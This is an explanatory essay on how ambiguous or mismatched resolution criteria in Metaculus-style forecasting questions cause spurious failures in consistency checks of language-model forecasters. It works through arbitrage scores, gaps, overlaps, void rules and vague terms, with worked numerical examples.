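# Spurious coherence violations caused by ambiguous resolution criteria in forecasting questions

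## What consistency checks measure and how mismatched questions mislead them

A forecasting question is a Yes/No question about the future. Platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold Markets publish these questions, and people or programs estimate the probability that the answer will be Yes. Each question has a one-line title, a body containing the detailed rules, called resolution criteria, and a resolution date, by which someone settles the answer. The criteria are often stricter than the title suggests. For example, one Metaculus question is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its body counts a landing only if at least one person arrives alive and performs a spacewalk on the surface, with public documentation. The body also accepts landings as late as 31 December 2030, even though the title says "before 2030".

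People usually judge a forecaster by comparing its predictions with the outcomes, but a question that resolves in 2050 has no outcome yet. Questions that have already resolved are an imperfect substitute when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may contain the answers. Human judgment is also a poor substitute for the true answer when the forecaster is better than the people judging it.

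Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed avoiding both problems by asking the system several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. In their example, a model gives Argentina a 50% probability of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% probability of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without doing so. If it gives less, we know before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

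Fluri and colleagues ran consistency checks on chess engines, on models that make legal judgments, and on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters. The rules of chess guarantee that rotating the board by 90 degrees cannot change who is winning if the position has no pawns and no castling rights. How the answers to two forecasting questions must relate depends instead on the wording of the questions. The researchers checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand, but acknowledged that some might still plausibly describe different events.

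*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting systems built on language models as competitive with expert humans but still prone to elementary contradictions, such as giving a candidate a higher probability of winning by 5% than of winning by 1%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested markets correctly. Such a disagreement can come from the models or from the questions used to test them.

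### From related questions to related probabilities

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, gave the idea a general form. Take a question set, meaning two or more questions x₁, …, xₙ that should stand in some logical relation R. Write F(x) for the probability that the forecaster gives to question x. A consistency check is a rule of the form

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies S(F(x_1), \dots, F(x_n))$$

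where S is an equation or inequality among the probabilities. For negation, R holds when exactly one of the two questions resolves Yes whatever happens, and S requires the two probabilities to sum to 1. To see why S follows, count the Yes answers. Under R there is always exactly one, so the expected number of Yes answers is 1, and the expected number of Yes answers is just the sum of the probabilities.

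Paleka and colleagues use ten checks. These are the main ones:

| Check | Questions asked | What R requires | What S requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P, N | Exactly one resolves Yes | F(P) + F(N) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P, Q | Both always resolve the same way | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Implication | P, Q | Q resolves Yes whenever P does | F(P) ≤ F(Q) |
| And/or | P, Q, "P and Q", "P or Q" | The two compound answers follow from the answers to P and Q | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) |
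| Conditional | P, "Q given P", "P and Q" | "Q given P" takes Q's answer if P resolves Yes, and is void otherwise | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) |

A void question is one that the organisers cancel and score for nobody. In the last row, "Q given P" is void whenever P resolves No.

Their test starts with base questions: 242 from Metaculus and Manifold that passed a quality filter, 2,621 that a language model wrote from news articles, and a further batch that a model wrote from lists of topics. GPT-4o then pairs every base question P with a question that should be its negation, and builds larger sets from pairs of mutually relevant questions, such as P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q". The forecaster answers each question in a separate query. A program then computes a violation score for each set, which is zero exactly when the forecasts satisfy S and grows as they depart from it.

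Only the second stage establishes R, and it does so through the wording of the questions. A model call before the forecasting stage rejects question sets that don't fit their intended structure, but the program that computes the score receives only probabilities and assumes that R holds. The forecaster sees one question at a time, so it answers each as worded and cannot know that the second was meant as the negation of the first.

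Paleka and colleagues formed each compound question as a single natural-looking question with one merged body, rather than listing the two original questions unchanged and adding the logical operation. They chose this format partly because an odd one might make a model behave differently. They conceded that making the merged resolution criteria match the compound event was not straightforward, and that only the newest language models of the time could do it.

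### The guaranteed bet behind the score

Their main violation score, the arbitrage score, is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. It draws on an old idea in probability theory, that if someone's probabilities break the rules, an opponent can choose bets that win however events turn out. The negation check is simple enough to work through by hand.

Let p be the forecast for a question and n the forecast for its negation. Imagine that a market maker quotes these as prices, and that a trader may move them. Under the logarithmic rule that Paleka and colleagues adopt, a trader who moves a price from a to b earns log b − log a dollars if the question resolves Yes, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it resolves No. (Logs are natural.) The trader wants prices that fit together, so she moves the question to some q and the negation to 1 − q. Her total profit is then

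- 2 log q − log( p(1 − n) ) if the question resolves Yes and its negation No;
- 2 log(1 − q) − log( (1 − p)n ) if the question resolves No and its negation Yes.

Raising q improves the first figure and worsens the second. The profit that she can count on is the smaller of the two, and it is largest where they are equal, which happens at

$$q = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-n)}}{\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}}$$

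Putting this q back into either line gives the score:

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-n)} + \sqrt{(1-p)n}\right)$$

V is zero when p + n = 1, because the sum inside the logarithm is then 1. For any other pair, the sum is less than 1 and V is positive.

If p = 0.5 and n = 0.6, the trader moves the question down to about 0.45 and its negation down to about 0.55, and she earns $0.010 whichever way the question resolves. Paleka and colleagues use this value as their threshold, so a set fails if V is 0.01 or more. They acknowledge that the exact number is arbitrary. Some tolerance makes sense because a model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and that small a difference is no reason to reject the model. The pair (0.5, 0.51) scores only 0.0001 and passes.

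The arbitrage score penalizes the same gap far more near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Fluri and colleagues had measured negation errors by the distance between p and 1 − n, which is 0.10 for both (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01). The arbitrage scores for these pairs are 0.010 and 0.057. This seems right for judging forecasters, because the difference between an 11% chance and a 1% chance matters more than the difference between 50% and 40%. But it also means that a small defect in the questions can raise the score a lot when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

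### A coherent forecaster that fails

One of the questions that Paleka and colleagues generated from the news asks whether India will have reported a "successful" winter season for its wheat and rapeseed crops by the end of August 2024. Its body sets a production target, and its last sentence makes the question resolve No if there is too little data to decide. Suppose a careless writer produces a plausible-looking negation by swapping "successful" for "unsuccessful" and reversing the target, but keeps that last sentence. If the ministry publishes no usable figures in time, both questions resolve No, which leaves a gap because the two questions should cover every case.

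Now give the pair to a forecaster who reads the rules carefully. She puts 50% on figures that show a good season, 40% on figures that show a bad one, and 10% on no usable figures. Her beliefs sum to 1 and there is nothing wrong with them. She answers 0.5 to the first question and 0.4 to the second, both correct reports of what she believes. Her score is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4}\right) \approx 0.010$$

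and she fails. This is a spurious violation: the flag comes from an invalid question set, one whose questions do not stand in the relation that the check assumes.

The trader moves the two prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns a cent whether the season turns out good or bad. If no figures appear, both questions resolve No and she loses about 19 cents. The trade loses about one cent on average under the forecaster's own probabilities, so the forecaster should be happy to take the other side. The profit looked guaranteed only because the calculation takes the minimum over the outcomes that R allows, which do not include both questions resolving No.

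A second forecaster, who skims the titles and doesn't notice the missing-data rule, might answer 0.55 and 0.45. These sum to 1, so his violation score on this pair is zero, better than that of the first forecaster, who read the questions more carefully.

Near the extremes, a much smaller gap can fail the check. Another of their generated questions is titled "Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?", but its body requires astronauts to land on the surface and return safely. Someone who works from the title might write the negation as "Will Russia launch no manned mission to the Moon before 2030?" If a crewed flight circles the Moon without landing, both questions resolve No. A forecaster might give 2% to a landing and safe return, 94% to no launch at all, and 4% to a mission that launches but doesn't land and return safely. The answers 0.02 and 0.94 score about 0.011 and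 fail. The same four-point gap in the middle of the scale, say 0.5 and 0.46, scores under 0.002 and passes, so the mismatch goes unnoticed.

If the gap has probability g, and m is the midpoint between p and 1 − n, then V is approximately g² / (4m(1 − m)). Setting this equal to 0.01 gives the smallest gap that causes a failure: about 10 points when m is 0.5, 6 points when m is 0.1, and 2 points when m is 0.01. Many questions about dramatic events have forecasts of a few percent, so a rule that looks like a technicality can decide whether the set passes.

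The crop and Moon pairs also fail on a second score that Paleka and colleagues compute, which divides the error in the sum by the random noise expected from a forecaster who estimates each probability by sampling. A set fails if it scores above 0.129. The crop pair scores about 0.143 and the Moon pair about 0.144. Any score that is zero only when the two forecasts sum to 1 will penalise an honest answer to a pair with a gap.

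Two questions that should exclude each other can also overlap, meaning that both resolve Yes in some outcomes. An overlap pushes the sum of a coherent forecaster's probabilities above 1. With a 10% overlap and no gap, the honest answers might be 0.5 and 0.6, the same pair that marks the threshold.

Paleka and colleagues compare that threshold to giving the Republican and Democratic parties a total probability of 110% of winning the US presidential election. That total is incoherent because the two parties cannot both win, but a total of 90% is coherent because another candidate might win. A check that treated the two questions as negations of each other would therefore correctly flag the first forecast and wrongly flag the second.

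### Two claims in one test

Every consistency check tests both the forecaster's coherence and the assumed relation between the questions. If the questions are related by R, a coherent forecaster's probabilities satisfy S. When the probabilities do not satisfy S, either the forecaster is incoherent or the questions are not related by R, and the score alone does not show which.

Sometimes it is easy to confirm that questions are related in the way a consistency check assumes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) builds its events from ranges of stock returns, together with their unions and complements. Arithmetic fixes how these events relate, so a guaranteed profit from betting against the model's forecasts is evidence that the forecasts are incoherent. The relations between questions about elections, harvests or Moon landings depend on the resolution criteria, so someone has to read the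 criteria to confirm them.

The question sets are also used beyond the test they were written for. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the sets from Paleka and colleagues on a model before and after training to see whether training had made it more consistent. Yuan and colleagues use consistency violations in the training itself. They generate related questions with a language model, validate them, and penalise their forecaster by the squared error when its probabilities for a question and its complement don't sum to 1. If such a training set included the crop pair, the penalty would push reasonable forecasts of 0.5 and 0.4 towards a sum of 1, and the model would learn to ignore the chance that the figures never appear.

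## Deciding whether two questions are logically related

To find out whether two questions are logically related, we can treat each one as a function that takes a complete course of events up to the resolution date and returns Yes, No or void. The courses of events that give Yes make up the question's Yes-set, and consistency checks rely mostly on relations between Yes-sets. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) uses the same idea to match markets on different trading platforms.

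A course of events has to include everything the criteria depend on. In the crop example, that means both how much wheat the farmers harvest and whether the ministry publishes its figures in time.

The criteria of two questions usually distinguish only a few cases, even though nobody can list every possible future. One example is the earlier Russian Moon question and its supposed negation, "Will Russia launch no manned mission to the Moon before 2030?"

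| What happens before 2030 | Original question | Supposed negation |
|---|---|---|
| Russia launches no crewed Moon mission, and no Russian lands with anyone else | No | Yes |
| A Russian mission circles the Moon without landing | No | No |
| A Russian crew lands but does not return safely | No | No |
| A Russian crew lands and returns safely | Yes | No |
| China launches a joint mission, and a Russian in its crew lands and returns | Yes | Yes |

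The two rows with a double No are the gap described earlier. The last row is an overlap, which someone who compared only the titles would miss. It comes from a clause in the body of the original question, under which a joint mission counts if Russian astronauts are in the crew that lands, whether or not Russia launches it.

Each relation rules out certain combinations of answers:

| Relation | Yes-sets | What must never happen |
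|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Identical | One question resolves Yes and the other No |
| Implication from P to Q | P's lies inside Q's | P resolves Yes and Q No |
| Exclusion | Nothing in common | Both resolve Yes |
| Negation | Nothing in common, and together they cover every case | Both resolve Yes, or both resolve No |
| Partition (any number of questions) | Every case lies in exactly one | Two or more resolve Yes, or none does |

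A single possible course of events in the last column refutes the relation, but confirming it requires checking every case.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes a way to automate the listing. A language model receives the conditions of several prediction markets and returns every combination of answers that could occur together. The model was tried on 128 political markets whose structure allowed only one condition to come true, so the researchers knew the correct answers in advance. It returned malformed output for 4 markets. Of the other 124 answers, 101 passed all the researchers' tests and 23, almost a fifth, failed at least one.

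### When a question can be void

The table above leaves out void answers, which need separate treatment because the best forecasts for two questions can differ even if the questions have the same Yes-set. Paleka and colleagues score a void question as zero whatever the forecast was, so a forecaster who wants a good score can ignore the cases in which the question is void. If she gives probability y to Yes and n to No, the expected logarithmic score of a forecast f is y log f + n log(1 − f), which is highest at f = y/(y + n).

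Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance to the home team winning on Saturday, 40% to the team playing but not winning, and 20% to the match being cancelled. Her best answer to whether the home team will win is 50% if a cancellation voids the question, but 40% if a cancellation resolves it No. Both versions resolve Yes in the same cases, but a paraphrase check would find a difference of 10 percentage points.

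The other relations have the same problem:

- **Negation.** Pair the version that can be void with "Will the home team fail to win?" If a cancellation voids this question too, the answers are 0.5 and 0.5. If it resolves No, they sum to 0.9, and if it resolves Yes, they sum to 1.1.
- **Implication.** If P is void after a cancellation and Q resolves No, P can get the higher probability even though P's Yes-set lies inside Q's. The reverse arrangement is harmless, because ignoring cases in which neither question resolves Yes can only raise Q's probability.
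- **Exclusion and partition.** "If Anna is the nominee, will she win?" and "If Ben is the nominee, will he win?" can never both resolve Yes, but a coherent forecaster can give 0.9 to each.

The safe rule is to require every question in the set to be void in the same cases, then compare the Yes-sets in the remaining cases. Conditional checks are the exception, because the void answer is part of the relation. For the questions P, "Q given P" and "P and Q", Paleka and colleagues allow three outcomes: (Yes, Yes, Yes), (Yes, No, No) and (No, void, No). If "Q given P" is also void when some data is missing, there is a fourth outcome, and the equation for the check no longer has to hold.

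### What a coherent forecaster says when the relation fails

If two questions are not related the way the tester believes, a coherent forecaster's probabilities will differ from the expected pattern by an amount we can calculate. We assume below that no question is void.

US government agencies publish two main measures of consumer prices, the consumer price index (CPI) and the personal consumption expenditures index (PCE), and the two often differ. Let P be "Will inflation exceed 3% next year?", resolved by the CPI. Let Q have the same title but resolve by the PCE. Let N be "Will inflation be 3% or lower next year?", also resolved by the PCE. A forecaster holds these beliefs:

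| | PCE above 3% | PCE at 3% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| **CPI above 3%** | 30% | 15% |
| **CPI at 3% or lower** | 5% | 50% |

Her honest answers are 0.45 for P, 0.35 for Q and 0.65 for N.

Suppose first that the tester takes N for the negation of P. The two probabilities still sum to the expected number of Yes answers, but there are none in the gap and two in the overlap. If the gap has probability g and the overlap has probability o, then

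$$F(P) + F(N) = 1 - g + o$$

Here the overlap, o, is the 15% probability that only the CPI is above 3%, and the gap, g, is the 5% probability that only the PCE is. The sum should be 1 − 0.05 + 0.15 = 1.10, and it is. The and/or check gives the same formula, because "P or N" has probability 1 − g and "P and N" has probability o.

A gap and an overlap can also cancel each other out. If each had a probability of 15%, the forecasts would sum to 1 and pass, although the questions would fail to be negations of each other in 30% of cases. So a passing score is not evidence that the pair is valid.

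If the tester takes Q for a paraphrase of P, the cases in which both resolve Yes drop out of the comparison:

$$F(P) - F(Q) = \Pr(P \text{ Yes}, Q \text{ No}) - \Pr(P \text{ No}, Q \text{ Yes})$$

The difference can't be larger than the probability that the two answers differ, which is 20% here. The actual difference is 10 points because the mismatches occur in both directions and partly cancel out.

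The same equation applies to a supposed implication from P to Q. P's probability can exceed Q's by at most the probability that P is true and Q is false, which is 15%. Here the difference is 10 points. The opposite implication, from Q to P, is also false, since the PCE alone might be above 3%. But Q has the lower probability, so the check for that implication passes and the error goes unnoticed.

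With these forecasts, the negation check, the paraphrase check and the implication from P to Q all give a violation score of about 0.0105, just over the threshold. The gap and overlap in these formulas are the forecaster's own probabilities, so the effect of a mismatch on the score depends on how likely she thinks it is. A forecaster who is certain that the two indexes will fall on the same side of 3% should satisfy all three checks.

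### How strong "always" has to be

An implication holds if Q resolves Yes whenever P does, but "whenever" can mean different things. Paleka and colleagues require the check to hold for "all feasible" resolutions and don't define "feasible". A tester could choose any of these standards:

- **Logical:** Q follows from P by logic and the definitions in the questions.
- **Background:** Q follows from P together with facts that the tester has stated.
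- **Practical:** P without Q is possible but too unlikely to matter.

Paleka and colleagues come close to the logical standard when they instruct GPT-4o, which checks implications, to reject a pair if getting from P to Q needs "any additional assumptions". One of their worked examples pairs the question of whether at least 50 percent of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 with the question of whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents by 2050. They explain that the pair is invalid because nobody knows the world population in 2050. Whoever inferred Q from P probably took half of today's 8 billion people and concluded that Asia, with 4 billion, must pass 3 billion.

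Under the background standard, the pair is valid if the tester states that the world will have at least 6 billion people in 2050. Half of 6 billion is 3 billion, so the implication then follows by arithmetic.

The inference from P to Q is also valid in practice. For P to resolve Yes and Q to resolve No, Asia must have fewer than 3 billion people and hold half of the world's population, so the world must have fewer than 6 billion. INED's *Projections by continent*, a table the French demographic institute based on United Nations figures, puts the world population at 8.2 billion now and 9.7 billion in 2050, with Asia growing from 4.8 to 5.3 billion. Only an enormous catastrophe would produce a counterexample.

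If "by 2050" means "at any time before 2050", Q resolves Yes whatever happens, because Asia's population has already passed 3 billion. The current population of Asia is then the only background fact needed to establish the implication.

The main argument for the logical standard is that a violation then shows only incoherence. Someone who expects a catastrophe to kill billions of people may be badly wrong about the future without contradicting herself. The standard also lets reviewers settle a disagreement by reading the questions, without having to agree about demography.

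This rule excludes many natural pairs and is hard to apply strictly. The first worked example in the same instructions accepts the inference from "A computer can receive emails" to "A computer is connected to the internet". But computers on a closed office network can email each other without an internet connection. The inference relies on an assumption about how people normally use email, so the example breaks the rule it is supposed to illustrate.

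The background standard keeps more of these pairs and states the assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it. But the forecaster sees only the questions, so if the tester records the assumption in a separate file, a forecaster who disagrees with it can fail the check for that reason. The tester can avoid this by writing the assumption into both questions, for example by making them void if the world has fewer than 6 billion people. The assumption is then part of the resolution criteria, and the pair meets the logical standard.

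The violation score already tolerates small differences, which supports the practical standard. An exception with a probability of 0.5% has almost no effect when the forecasts are near the middle of the scale, but it takes up about a quarter of the tolerance when they are around 1%. However, applying this standard requires the tester to forecast how likely the exception is. That forecast is least reliable when the forecaster may know more than the tester, which is also when consistency checks are most useful.

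The logical standard is the best default for a coherence test, with any assumptions written into the questions. A tester who accepts a pair on practical grounds should record the exception and a rough upper limit on its probability. The instructions rightly exclude the Asia pair. Including it would do no noticeable harm, but a validator that accepts "obviously true" assumptions will also accept some false ones.

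### Vague terms and the need for an answer

Some criteria have no clear boundary, so it isn't obvious which courses of events belong to the Yes-set. In another example from Paleka and colleagues' instructions, P defines an epidemic of meningococcal disease as an infection rate above 15 per 100,000 people over two weeks, while Q only requires that the disease infect "a large number of people" quickly. In a country of 10 million, P's threshold is 1,500 people, which is a borderline case of "a large number". The instructions reject the pair because Q only makes the definition vaguer.

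Philosophers disagree about what to believe in borderline cases. Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and that a sentence is true if it is true under all of them. If "large" could mean more than 1,000 or more than 5,000, then "1,500 is a large number" is neither true nor false. "1,500 is or is not a large number" is still true, because it holds under both meanings. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: LEM and determinate truth value*, the philosopher Hartry Field described this view as probably the most widely accepted approach to vague language.

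Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, argues that a person's degree of belief in a vague claim should equal the probability she gives to its being clearly true. Suppose someone gives 50% to an outbreak that is clearly large, 30% to one that is clearly not large, and 20% to a borderline case. On this account, her degree of belief should be 0.5 that the outbreak will be large and 0.3 that it will not. These sum to 0.8, which is 1 minus the probability of a borderline case, even though she remains certain that the outbreak will either be large or not. Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, raises objections to this account and doubts that Field can meet them.

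A forecaster who reported 0.5 for a question and 0.3 for its negation would have a violation score of about 0.043, far above the threshold. If Field is right, those are reasonable beliefs about the outbreak. But they are usually the wrong answers to forecasting questions, because someone has to resolve the questions. Field mentions that a person who has made a bet can sensibly wonder whether she has won it. Similarly, there will be a fact about whether the resolver counts 1,500 as a large number, even if there is no fact about whether it is one.

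The forecaster therefore has to predict the decision. If she expects the resolver to call the outbreak large in three-fifths of the borderline cases, she should answer 0.62 and 0.38. Her two probabilities sum to 1, provided that the resolver always gives the questions opposite answers.

The resolver might not do so. Under the default rule in the body of the Russian Moon question, the question resolves No if the information is ambiguous, unless a space agency confirms the mission's success. If both epidemic questions had a similar rule, they would both resolve No in every borderline case. The right answers would then be 0.5 and 0.3 after all, because there would be a 20% chance of falling in the gap where neither question resolves Yes. Two resolvers working separately could also create an overlap if each resolved their own question Yes in borderline cases. Adding "not" to a vague title makes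 a negation only if the rules also ensure that exactly one of the two questions resolves Yes in each borderline case.

### The letter and the intent of a rule

Even without vague words, two careful readers can disagree about which outcomes the same criteria resolve to Yes. Paleka and colleagues present a generated question about whether the United Kingdom will deploy a public surveillance system with real-time facial recognition. Under the first criterion in the question body, the system counts if it operates in "any part" of the country's public spaces. Under a later one, a partial deployment, such as one limited to a single city, counts if the government intends to expand it nationwide.

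Suppose the system operates permanently in London and the government has no plans to expand it. Under a literal reading of the opening sentence, the question resolves Yes. The later clause suggests that the question's writer wanted to count only national systems, in which case it resolves No. Someone who follows the apparent intent might write the negation as "Will the UK have no facial recognition system that is nationwide or intended to become so?" A forecaster who reads the original question literally will expect both questions to resolve Yes in the London case. If she gives that case a 15% probability, her probabilities for the two questions will sum to 1.15.

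A human reviewer complained that the question's body didn't specify which news organisations could confirm the deployment, and supplied a fixed list of six. The revised body still contains both conflicting sentences about partial deployment. Such a conflict is easy to overlook in a single question, because it only causes trouble when the London case comes up or when someone writes a second question that has to match.

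A tester can apply the supervaluationists' test by working out the Yes-sets under each reasonable reading of the rules, using the same reading for both questions, and accepting the pair only if the relation holds under every reading. The surveillance pair fails because the London case falls in both Yes-sets under the literal reading. The test assumes that the forecaster and the resolver will apply one reading to both questions. If they might not, the tester also has to compare the literal reading of one question with the intended reading of the other.

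### Why matching past answers are not enough

Past resolutions of similar pairs are not enough to validate a question pair, because a resolved pair shows the answers for only one course of events, while the forecaster had to spread her probability over all possible courses.

In *Two Models of Event Finality*, Nechepurenko (2026) wants to compare how long Polymarket and Kalshi, two prediction markets that settle contracts differently, take to reach a final result. This requires pairs of contracts on the same event. He points out that two contracts can settle with the same answer and still differ in their thresholds, time zones, or rules for postponed events and corrected data. Those differences would have led to different payouts if events had gone another way.

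For his strictest category of matches, Nechepurenko requires the payouts to agree in every admissible state of the world, including cancellations and revisions to the data. Two reviewers must compare the archived rules independently, without seeing the durations that the study will compare. Matching contracts must have the same final answer, but that alone does not establish a match. Nechepurenko reports no matched pairs yet, so his paper supports the principle but gives no estimate of how often contracts that look alike differ in their rules.

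The same reasoning applies to negations. Suppose a template for writing negations leaves a gap in each pair, and the gap has a probability of 10%. If the outcomes are independent, there is still a 12% chance that 20 pairs in a row resolve with exactly one Yes. If the gap has a probability of 4%, the chance is 44%.

A pair in which both questions resolve No is much more informative, since a single such pair shows that the questions aren't negations of each other, unless one was resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues used a language model with internet access to resolve their news-based questions and estimated its error rate at less than 5%. At that rate, wrong answers could be as common as the gaps the tester is looking for, so the tester should find the clause that made both questions resolve No before discarding the template.

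## Comparing the resolution criteria of two questions

Since past answers can't show that two questions match, the tester has to compare the written rules. It is easier to spot a stray clause by going one field at a time. For each question, write down:

- what counts as the event;
- the threshold and its unit;
- the start and end of the window, and the time zone;
- the source that decides the answer, and any further confirmation that the rules require;
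- what happens if the source later corrects its figures;
- when the question is void.

The entries come from the body of each question. Where the body doesn't specify something, the entry is "not stated", because forecasters will fill in those blanks themselves. The next step is to check that each title agrees with its own body.

If one question is meant to be the negation of the other, the original should be compared with the opposite of its negation. For example, the original might be "Will at least 1,000 people attend?" and its intended negation "Will fewer than 900 people attend?" The opposite of the second question is "Will at least 900 people attend?", and the original is stricter than that. This leaves a gap in which both questions resolve No, as they would with an audience of 950. If the original were looser, say "Will at least 800 people attend?", the two questions would overlap,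 and an audience of 850 would resolve both Yes.

The table applies this to each field. The last column shows what goes wrong if a tester treats the opposite of question B as the negation of question A.

| Field | Question A | Question B | Relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A NATO member shoots down a drone over any NATO territory | A NATO member shoots down a drone over its own territory | B implies A | Overlap |
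| Threshold | Harvest at least 5% above average | Harvest at or above average | A implies B | Gap |
| Unit | Total harvest above average | Harvest per hectare above average | Neither implies the other | Both |
| Start of window | Law passes between 15 October and 31 December | Law passes between 1 October and 31 December | A implies B | Gap |
| End of window | Landing by 31 December 2030 | Landing by 31 December 2029 | B implies A | Overlap |
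| Time zone | Signed by midnight in Washington | Signed by midnight UTC on the same date | B implies A | Overlap |
| Source | Central Park reaches 90°F | LaGuardia Airport reaches 90°F | Neither implies the other | Both |
| Confirmation | Two newspapers report the event by the deadline, and it happened | The event happens by the deadline | A implies B | Gap |
| Revisions | First published figure above 3% | Final figure above 3% | Neither implies the other | Both |
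| Void rule | Void if the match is cancelled | No if the match is cancelled | Same Yes-set | Forecasts need not sum to 1 |

Two questions often differ in several fields at once. If A is stricter than B in every field that differs, A still implies B. If A is stricter in one field and looser in another, there is likely to be both a gap and an overlap.

### The event and how to measure it

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models search the web, write forecasting questions and later resolve them. Its sample questions are more precise than most, but two of them have different location rules. One asks whether a NATO member will shoot down a Russian drone "over NATO territory". The other, about crewed aircraft, requires the shooting to take place inside "that same member's national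 airspace". A Dutch fighter that shoots something down over Poland would satisfy the location rule for drones but not the one for crewed aircraft. Someone who copies the location rule from one question while writing a partner for the other will introduce a mismatch that is barely visible in the titles.

Even a single question can set inconsistent thresholds. The crop question from Paleka and colleagues defines a successful season in two ways. Its opening sentence requires yields "meeting or exceeding" the average of the past five years, but the body later requires combined production of wheat and rapeseed "at least 5% above" the five-year average.

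Suppose someone writes the negation from the opening sentence and asks whether yields will fall below the average. Assume for simplicity that yields and production rise and fall together. If the resolver applies the 5% definition to the original, a season 2% above average resolves both questions No. Such seasons are common because a crop whose output grows from year to year will usually be a little above its own five-year average. A forecaster might give 31% to a season at least 5% above average, 23% to one below average, and 46% to something in between. Her honest answers of 0.31 and 0.23 have a violation score of about 0.24, which is 24 times the threshold.

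Yield is the harvest per hectare and production is the total harvest, so the two don't always move together. If farmers plant less land, yields can beat the average while production falls short of it. If they plant more land in a dry year, the reverse can happen. India also grows far more wheat than rapeseed, so the rapeseed harvest could fail without much effect on the combined production of the two crops.

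These defects spread when a model uses a question as a template. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o vary one or two elements of their news-based questions, such as the country or the company, which turned 221 questions into 4,763. The Pakistani version of the crop question, about wheat and sugarcane, repeats both flaws. It also measures something different, because Pakistan harvests far more sugarcane than wheat by weight, so the combined total mostly reflects the sugarcane harvest.

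Averages and rounding also need checking. Bosse and colleagues ask whether aid trucks collected from the Gaza crossings in December 2025 will total at least 2,170, which they describe as an average of at least 70 per day. A paraphrase that uses "at least 70 trucks per day" could mean at least 70 every day, which is much stricter. They also ask whether coal's share of US electricity generation will be at least 16.00%. With a published share of 15.97%, the answer is No, but a resolver given the wording "at least 16%" might round up and answer Yes.

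### Deadlines and titles

The body of the earlier SpaceX question sets a deadline of the end of 2030, a year later than its title. Suppose a tester works from the title and writes the negation as "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?" The different deadlines create an overlap, because both questions resolve Yes if a crew lands and performs its spacewalk in 2030. The body also requires a spacewalk that the title doesn't mention, which creates a gap. If a crew lands in 2029 and nobody goes outside, both questions resolve No.

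A forecaster who gives 1% to a successful landing before 2030 and 3% to one during 2030 will answer 0.04 and 0.99. She fails, with a violation score just over 0.010. A forecaster who knows more about spaceflight would probably pass. Launch windows to Mars open only about every 26 months, and crews that leave in the window of late 2028 and early 2029 would mostly arrive in 2029. She might give almost no probability to a landing in 2030, so the extra year would hardly affect her answers. The same one-year difference would matter more in a question about an election or a new law, since those can happen in any year.

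A program that compares deadlines can miss these errors if it reads the wrong field. Paleka and colleagues store a resolution date with each question but show the forecaster only the title and body. The SpaceX question and the Russian Moon question both have 31 December 2030 in the date field, but the body of the Moon question requires the mission to finish before 1 January 2030. A program that compared only the stored dates would find no difference, although the forecaster sees deadlines a year apart. The pipeline also uses this field to date compound questions, giving each one the latest date among its components.

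Writers forget the start of the window more often than the end. Paleka and colleagues tell their question-writing model that it can end a title with either "by August 2024" or "in August 2024", whichever fits better. If the event happens in July, the "by" version resolves Yes and the "in" version resolves No. The "in" version implies the "by" version, but they aren't equivalent, so if the opposite of the "in" version is used as the negation of the "by" version, a July event makes both the "by" question and its supposed negation resolve Yes.

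Many questions have no stated start date. One asks whether Hawaii will enact new restrictions on carrying weapons such as blades by August 2024. The model that wrote it was told to pretend the date was 1 October 2023, but the stored creation date is 30 June 2024. If Hawaii had enacted such a law in February 2024, the answer would depend on which date the resolver used as the start, and the forecaster can see neither date. Bosse and colleagues avoid this problem in many of their questions by stating both the start and end dates, though some of these questions start on 1 October and others on 15 October.

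For questions about statistics, the period a figure covers is separate from its publication date. Another question from Paleka and colleagues asks whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years between 1 October 2024 and 1 January 2028. The only full calendar years in that window are 2025, 2026 and 2027, and nobody can publish a growth figure for all of 2027 by the first day of 2028. A resolver could therefore answer Yes only by accepting a figure published after the deadline. Bosse and colleagues ask whether measles cases reported by the CDC, the US public-health agency, will reach 2,000 by 31 December 2025. A second question about the total number of cases in 2025 would also include those that doctors reported the following January, so it could resolve Yes when the original resolves No.

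Time zones rarely matter, and when they do it is usually near a deadline, when governments and negotiators tend to act. Most of the sample questions from Bosse and colleagues use UTC, but one about Spanish football uses Central European Time and one about a summit in South Korea uses Korean time. If a president signs an order at 8 p.m. on 31 December in Washington, it is already 1 January in UTC, so the order meets a Washington deadline but misses a UTC one. If the questions also have a fixed start date, the UTC window opens and closes a few hours earlier, so neither question implies the other.

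### Sources, confirmation and corrections

Kalshi's market on the highest temperature in New York resolves by the official station in Central Park, while the corresponding Polymarket market uses LaGuardia Airport. Gebele and Matthes report that the temperatures recorded at the two sites frequently differ. They found the mismatch when they rechecked markets they had classified as equivalent, comparing the stated criteria and, where they could, the final outcomes. It was the only mismatch they observed, and both their human annotator and their language-model pipeline had missed it.

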